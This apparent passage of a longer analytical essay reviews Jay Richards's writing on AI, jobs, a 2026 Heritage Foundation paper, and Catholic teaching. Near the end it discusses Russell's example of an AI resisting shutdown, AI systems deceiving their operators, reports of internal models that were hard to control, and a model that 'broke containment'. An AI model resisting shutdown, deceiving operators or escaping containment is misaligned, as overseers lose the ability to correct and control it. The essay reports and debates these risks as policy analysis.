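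Garreth Bloor, writing for Econlib, liked Richards's emphasis on virtue and noted that the United States had more job openings than unemployed people at the time. He contrasted Richards's advice to move away from declining towns with the view of Thomas Woods, another defender of markets, that so much moving weakens extended families and leaves the state to fill the gap. Bloor also thought Richards had some sympathy for a basic income, under conditions unlikely to arise, but Richards sounds much more hostile to it in his interviews.

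Jacob Bruggeman reviewed the book for the Russell Kirk Center and called it an accessible and necessary answer to apocalyptic forecasts. He acknowledged that some readers might find its portraits of nostalgic liberals and conservatives cartoonish, and he expected critics of laissez-faire to object to leaving the fate of millions to the market. None of the three reviewers asked whether Richards's philosophy of mind supports his forecast about jobs.

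### Replacing a person and replacing a worker

In a lecture for the Acton Institute, Richards said that predictions of mass joblessness rest more on bad philosophy than on evidence. He told Biola that if people are more than machines, then "by definition machines can't literally replace us." That follows if replacing someone means taking their place as a person, but an employer who replaces a bookkeeper only needs the books done.

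Richards told Human Progress that a good enough tractor is not going to become an ox, but tractors did not have to become animals to replace them. American farms had more than 20 million horses and mules around the time of the First World War and about 3 million by 1960. The World Economic Forum's *Death to machines?* (2014) applied this kind of reasoning to shops and other services, where computer programs and people are close substitutes. Without considering whether the programs were conscious, it concluded that there seemed to be no technical obstacle to making workers redundant across much of the service economy.

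Unlike horses, people can retrain, start businesses and spend money on one another's work. Richards also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that both sides can gain from trade even if one is worse at everything, so long as each concentrates on what it does relatively well. This is a reason to expect that people will always have something to do, but it does not guarantee them a decent wage. If software can do a clerk's daily work for a dollar, an employer has little reason to pay the clerk more than a dollar a day for it. Richards himself stresses that digital goods can be copied almost without limit. This makes the competition more severe, although computing power still costs money.

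### The evidence by late 2026

More than eight years after *The Human Advantage* came out in June 2018, the United States does not have mass unemployment. HRD America reported an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, the same as in that month, in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). However, hiring had stalled, and the unemployment rate does not reflect falling wages or count people who have stopped looking for work.

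Layoffs linked to AI are still a small share of the total. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count may be too high if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and too low because it misses jobs they never filled. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centers were 319,000 above trend. This fits Richards's expectation that technology creates new work, and his view that skilled physical trades are hard to automate.

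So far, his employment forecast has been more accurate than predictions that half of all jobs would soon disappear. He also expected machines to take over most routine work within twenty years, by 2038, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast.

His account of what machines can do has fared much worse. He told Human Progress that AI was "almost all marketing hype" and that its algorithms did nothing beyond what their designers first intended. In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The model's designers could not have built in this result, because nobody knew it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) simplified and strengthened the proof. In November 2026 AI also contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis,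 one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Richards could say that human beings chose the problems and care about the answers, and that a program that wants nothing has not exercised creative freedom. That may be true, but these proofs are new and meaningful to mathematicians, and producing such proofs used to take skilled people. AI is also doing more of the ordinary tasks in research. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that, of the tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help, up from 23 percent in March.

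This makes it harder to rely on Richards's distinction between routine work, which he expected machines to take, and creative work, which he expected to remain human. Goldman found AI hurting employment in customer service, which fits his forecast, but also in marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry. In 2019 he had advised students to combine a liberal arts degree with a practical skill such as coding or graphic design. By the end of 2022 he thought coders were more exposed than people whose main skill was working with others.

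## AI policy at the Heritage Foundation in 2026

Richards's writing on AI in 2026 is mostly about policy. In May he wrote two articles for The Daily Signal, one on data centers and one on a papal encyclical. On 23 June Heritage published *Technology and the Human Person* (Swanson and Richards 2026), a longer paper he wrote with Bret Swanson. It surveys the policy questions that AI raises and recommends a general outlook for conservatives.

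Swanson had just joined the Heritage Foundation, which named him director of its Center for Technology and the Human Person on 1 June (Heritage Foundation, 2026). He had founded a technology research firm, Entropy Economics, in 2008, and was a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) from 2013 to 2023. He is listed first on the paper, and because he and Richards wrote it together, no sentence in it shows what Richards alone thinks. Richards's own two articles are safer guides to his views. The paper carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect Heritage's views, despite the one-voice rule in the advertisement for Swanson's job.

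### A survey of the field

Swanson and Richards expect AI to bring more change than computers, the internet and mobile phones combined. They compare the roughly $2.2 trillion that American companies and investors spent building the internet over three decades with an estimate that AI will take $7.6 trillion in the next five years. They then cover eleven themes, from chip factories and nuclear power to gene editing.

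They propose few measures. Several themes end in questions, such as how to rebuild American chip manufacturing without wasteful subsidies. They explain that technology policy has a long history of well-meant mistakes and policymakers should understand the situation before they act. Their caution is reasonable for a center with a new director, but it makes the paper hard to judge, because few of its recommendations are definite enough to turn out right or wrong.

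### Three axes of opinion

In the most original part of the paper, Swanson and Richards map the AI debate along three axes, each with a camp at either end. They argue that the familiar left-right spectrum does not fit the debate.

| Axis | One camp | The opposite camp | Policy the paper prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Deflationists: AI advances are incremental and overhyped | Inflationists: current trends are revolutionary | Prudent inflationism: take the transformation seriously and avoid hype |
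| Value | Transhumanists and post-humanists: people should use technology to escape death and the limits of the body | Neo-Luddites: new technology is almost entirely harmful | Reject both, and make technology serve human dignity |
| Safety | Effective altruists: AI threatens humanity, so governments and global bodies must intervene | Accelerationists: the benefits far outweigh the risks | Balanced safeguards under US control, without global controls or reckless dismissal of concerns |

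The paper's view of the pace of AI progress is far from what Richards was saying a few years earlier. Around the end of 2022 he called AI "almost all marketing hype". By 20 May 2026, in *America Won’t Lose the AI Race for Lack of Ideas* (Richards, 2026), he was calling it the most powerful general-purpose technology of the age, and perhaps of any age. He did not mention that he had changed his mind, but the technology had improved enormously in between.

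Prudent inflationism is a sensible attitude, but a policymaker cannot use it to tell hype from a sound forecast. Swanson and Richards do not always manage this themselves. They predict that AI will cause a bigger upheaval than the internet did, then remark that it would cause much less anxiety if its inventors had called it "stochastic statistical modeling", although a different name would not make the upheaval any smaller.

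Separating pace from safety is useful because people combine the two in unexpected ways. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence but that trying is still dangerous. He is a deflationist who worries about safety, and the paper's categories don't include him because it describes the worried camp as inflationists.

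Swanson and Richards think wise policy probably lies in the "Golden Mean" between the extremes. The phrase comes from Aristotle's ethics, where courage, for example, lies between cowardice and rashness. The idea works less well for partly factual questions, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could lose control of it, because one of the extremes may be right.

They also place most Americans in a "muddled middle" of uncertain and mixed views. Conti (2026) reads recent polls differently in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, an essay for the magazine Compact. He finds that attitudes mostly run from "ambivalence to horror", which would put the middle of public opinion well toward the pessimistic end.

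### Jobs and basic income

Swanson and Richards think AI may bring a historic rise in productivity, and with it higher wages and more time for family and worship. They also expect "wrenching changes" for many jobs and companies. They find it more plausible that work will change radically than that people will become obsolete, as Richards did in *The Human Advantage*. They admit that conservatives prepared badly for globalization, which made the country richer while hurting particular industries and towns, and they want the movement to do better this time. They cite health care as an example of the difficulty. They call it bloated and hope AI will make it cheaper, but it employs millions of Americans.

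They reject the future that Elon Musk has predicted, in which few people need to work and the government pays everyone a universal basic income. They write that such a world would "almost certainly be dystopian" because people need meaningful work to be happy. Richards used to object that supporters of a basic income were relying on a false forecast. The new argument is stronger in one respect, since it would hold even if the forecast came true. But it is an argument against a world without work and only indirectly against the payments, because if machines did take most jobs, denying people an income would not give them back their meaningful work.

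### Children and schools

Swanson and Richards worry most about the threats to children. They fear that AI-driven recommendations will feed young people addictive content and pornography and weaken their attention. They argue that parents could mostly keep children away from bad television, but that social media often bypasses parents and AI will make this worse.

They are hopeful that AI could be an endlessly patient tutor that adapts to each child. But they want children to still learn to read closely, write essays and do multiplication, because children need those skills to use the tools well. They ask for more power for parents and "age-appropriate limits", without saying what the limits should be or who should enforce them. Two months later, *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, another conservative think tank, was more specific. Its list of "concrete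 guardrails" includes age verification and parental oversight of AI companions.

### State laws, China and calls for a pause

Swanson and Richards say they are thankful that the federal system spreads power, but they fear that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would destroy America's competitive edge. States are proposing hundreds of AI bills, and the technology changes faster than legislatures can work. They compare this to the long arguments over broadband and internet regulation. They do not explicitly call for Congress to override the states, though that would be the obvious remedy.

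Their main reason for haste is China. They dismiss calls to pause AI in a single sentence, as incompatible with staying ahead of America's adversaries. Richards expands on this in his article on data centers, where he writes that the United States has eight times the computing capacity of any other country, but that China can take the land and water it needs and build coal plants without worrying much about local critics. He argues that AI is advancing so quickly that a lead of even six months "could prove decisive".

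This is a serious argument against a pause by the United States alone. It has less force against a pause that China would join, which some advocates want. A joint pause would raise the problem of whether each country could check that the other had stopped, which Swanson and Richards do not discuss. They say that some people want global governance through an alliance between the United States and "Communist China", and their endnote cites a 2024 United Nations report. That report made much more modest proposals, including a scientific panel, regular policy talks and a fund to help poorer countries, and did not recommend creating an international AI agency at that stage.

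Richards is more sympathetic to local opposition. In Box Elder County, Utah, about 4,000 people filed formal objections to a proposed data center, and the developers withdrew their application for now. Richards repeats the claim that foreign money is behind such campaigns, citing a finding that foreign sources spent some $39 million on them. He also grants that some of the complaints make sense, including those about electricity prices. He wants to keep local control and still get the data centers built, but does not say what should happen when a county refuses. *The Server Farms of Mammon*, an essay in the conservative magazine The American Mind, starts from the residents' side, describing how more than 200 people packed a meeting in Mercer County, Kentucky, over a 555-acre project on farmland.

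### Anthropic and the Department of War

The paper's most concrete case is a contract dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Department of War. According to Swanson and Richards, Anthropic's contract prohibited using its product for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without meaningful human input. The department insisted on being free to pursue every lawful use. It could have stopped working with Anthropic, but instead treated the company as a hostile risk to the supply chain. The dispute went to court, but the White House soon asked to make Anthropic's most advanced model, Mythos, available to all federal agencies.

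They use the case to show that the Trump administration's policy is no "libertarian free-for-all". Their account leans toward Anthropic, though they never say who was right. They write that the government in effect tried to renegotiate a contract it had already signed, and "went further" than it needed to. This is unusual criticism from a foundation so close to the administration. They also report that the company did not object in principle to autonomous weapons, and objected only because it thought the technology was not yet reliable enough.

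### The encyclical and subsidiarity

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about AI and human dignity. He signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which responded to the Industrial Revolution. Ten days later, Richards (2026) welcomed the encyclical, both as a Catholic and as a policy analyst, in *Pope Leo’s Message in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*.

He agrees with Leo that human dignity does not depend on what people produce, and that AI can imitate a person but has no conscience or empathy. He supports the second point with Searle's Chinese Room argument against strong AI, which imagines someone who knows no Chinese giving perfect answers to written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. His favorite part of the encyclical is its criticism of transhumanism. Leo says human limits are part of what a person is, because people grow in love and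 openness to God through their weakness.

Richards disagrees with Leo over regulation. Leo discusses mass unemployment at length, but Richards considers it "at best, a conjecture" and fears that politicians could use it to justify harmful rules. He also warns of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies help write the rules and use them to shut out smaller rivals. His example is a 2020 conference at which the Pontifical Academy for Life produced a joint statement calling for new forms of regulation, whose signatories included executives from IBM and Microsoft. This shows that the two companies were comfortable with the idea of regulation, but not that they gained anything from it.

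He then appeals to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well. He concludes that centralized global regulation "would almost surely become a tool of the powerful".

Leo applies subsidiarity differently. In *Magnifica Humanitas* he writes that large technology companies, not the state, are the highest level in the digital world and set the conditions of everyday life. He argues that subsidiarity therefore requires these companies to accept independent checks and give people a way to challenge their decisions. He also says it does not excuse the state from acting, and calls on states and transnational institutions to ensure fair rules so that schools, churches and local groups have a say.

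Richards leaves this out of his article. His warning is compatible with much of what Leo wrote, since Leo also fears concentrated power and, in his passages on subsidiarity, calls for cooperation between many levels rather than a single world regulator. But the danger Leo describes already exists when nobody regulates, because the companies then make the rules themselves. Richards says a good deal about how regulation could strengthen the companies but very little about this danger.

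The paper's complaint about state laws also fits awkwardly with subsidiarity, since a state legislature is closer to the people than Congress. A defender could reply that companies sell the same AI model in all fifty states, so one large state's rules may govern everyone. That would be a good case for federal rules, and supporters of international rules make the same argument about countries.

### The picture of the safety camp

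Swanson and Richards equate the worried side of the safety debate with effective altruists, whom they call "secular doomers". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the best ways of doing good. Swanson and Richards say its members fear sentient killer robots, the Singularity (a point at which technological growth runs out of control), AIs that generate more AIs, and a dangerous superintelligence.

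The sentient robots are a caricature, because the usual argument for danger does not depend on machines being able to feel. It starts from a capable system whose goal differs from what people really want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. A more capable system might likewise acquire money or deceive its operators, since both help with almost any goal. Richards believes that computers have no consciousness or intentions. He may be right, but a chess program can take its opponent's queen without having intentions in his sense.

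Richards leaves out a related problem in his article on the encyclical. He writes that AI reflects the nature and intentions of its makers, so the task is to make sure those intentions are good. Safety researchers also worry that well-meaning makers may be unable to get a system to do what they intend. Anthropic's doubt about the reliability of autonomous weapons was a simple example of this problem.

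The other fears on the list are real, and people inside the companies share them. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he believed it was building something that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10 percent. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down.

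In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Employees can overestimate the power of what they build, so the report does not prove that a catastrophe is likely. But their concern about control does not depend on whether a machine can feel anything.

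Most effective altruists are secular, but not everyone who worries about AI is. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, the theologian Charles Camosy (2026) argues that many people at the AI companies share the Catholic Church's vision of humanity, even though transhumanism has some influence there.

Swanson and Richards also claim that safety worries "nearly ground AI to a halt" under President Biden. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's release of both ChatGPT and GPT-4 while he was in office. They cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the administration had come close to limiting AI to two or three approved companies. Even if Andreessen was right, he was describing a plan rather than an actual slowdown in AI development.

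The paper is right that safety worries cross party lines. Less than three months after it came out, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders headlined the same "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. But the paper's table attributes the worried side entirely to effective altruists. In September, when Trump was calling AI risk a hoax, Nicastro noticed Trump's supporters using effective altruism as a "boogeyman."

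### Conservatives on either side

Richards holds a position between conservatives who want much firmer control of AI and others who think the danger is mostly imaginary. In June, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, published an essay in The Free Press titled *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*. Nicastro, writing in The American Conservative, also thinks the need for a political response is becoming urgent.

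Two writers at AEI, Swanson's former employer, are more dismissive. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, attributes calls to ban superintelligence to a dislike of the risk and disruption of market capitalism. Harper (2026), in *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us*, argues that an AI "loosed on the world" would have no reason or impulse to harm anyone. This is a good answer to the fear of malicious robots but a poor one to Russell's example, in which the robot's task gives it a reason to do harm.

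Richards does not appear to have published anything on AI under his own name since the June paper, but Swanson has, and he has moved closer to the dismissive side. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, published in July, Swanson (2026) complained of "thousands of anti-AI bills" in the states and accused "safety-ists" of overestimating the harm AI could do. He still wanted action on children, families and jobs, but he also argued that good AI can counter bad AI, which he and Richards had listed five weeks earlier as an accelerationist belief.

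As evidence, Swanson cited an incident in which an internal OpenAI model "broke containment" and the company Hugging Face used a Chinese open-source model to repel the attack. The incident supports his case for many competing models. It is also an example of an AI system getting out of its developer's control, which is what the safety camp fears.
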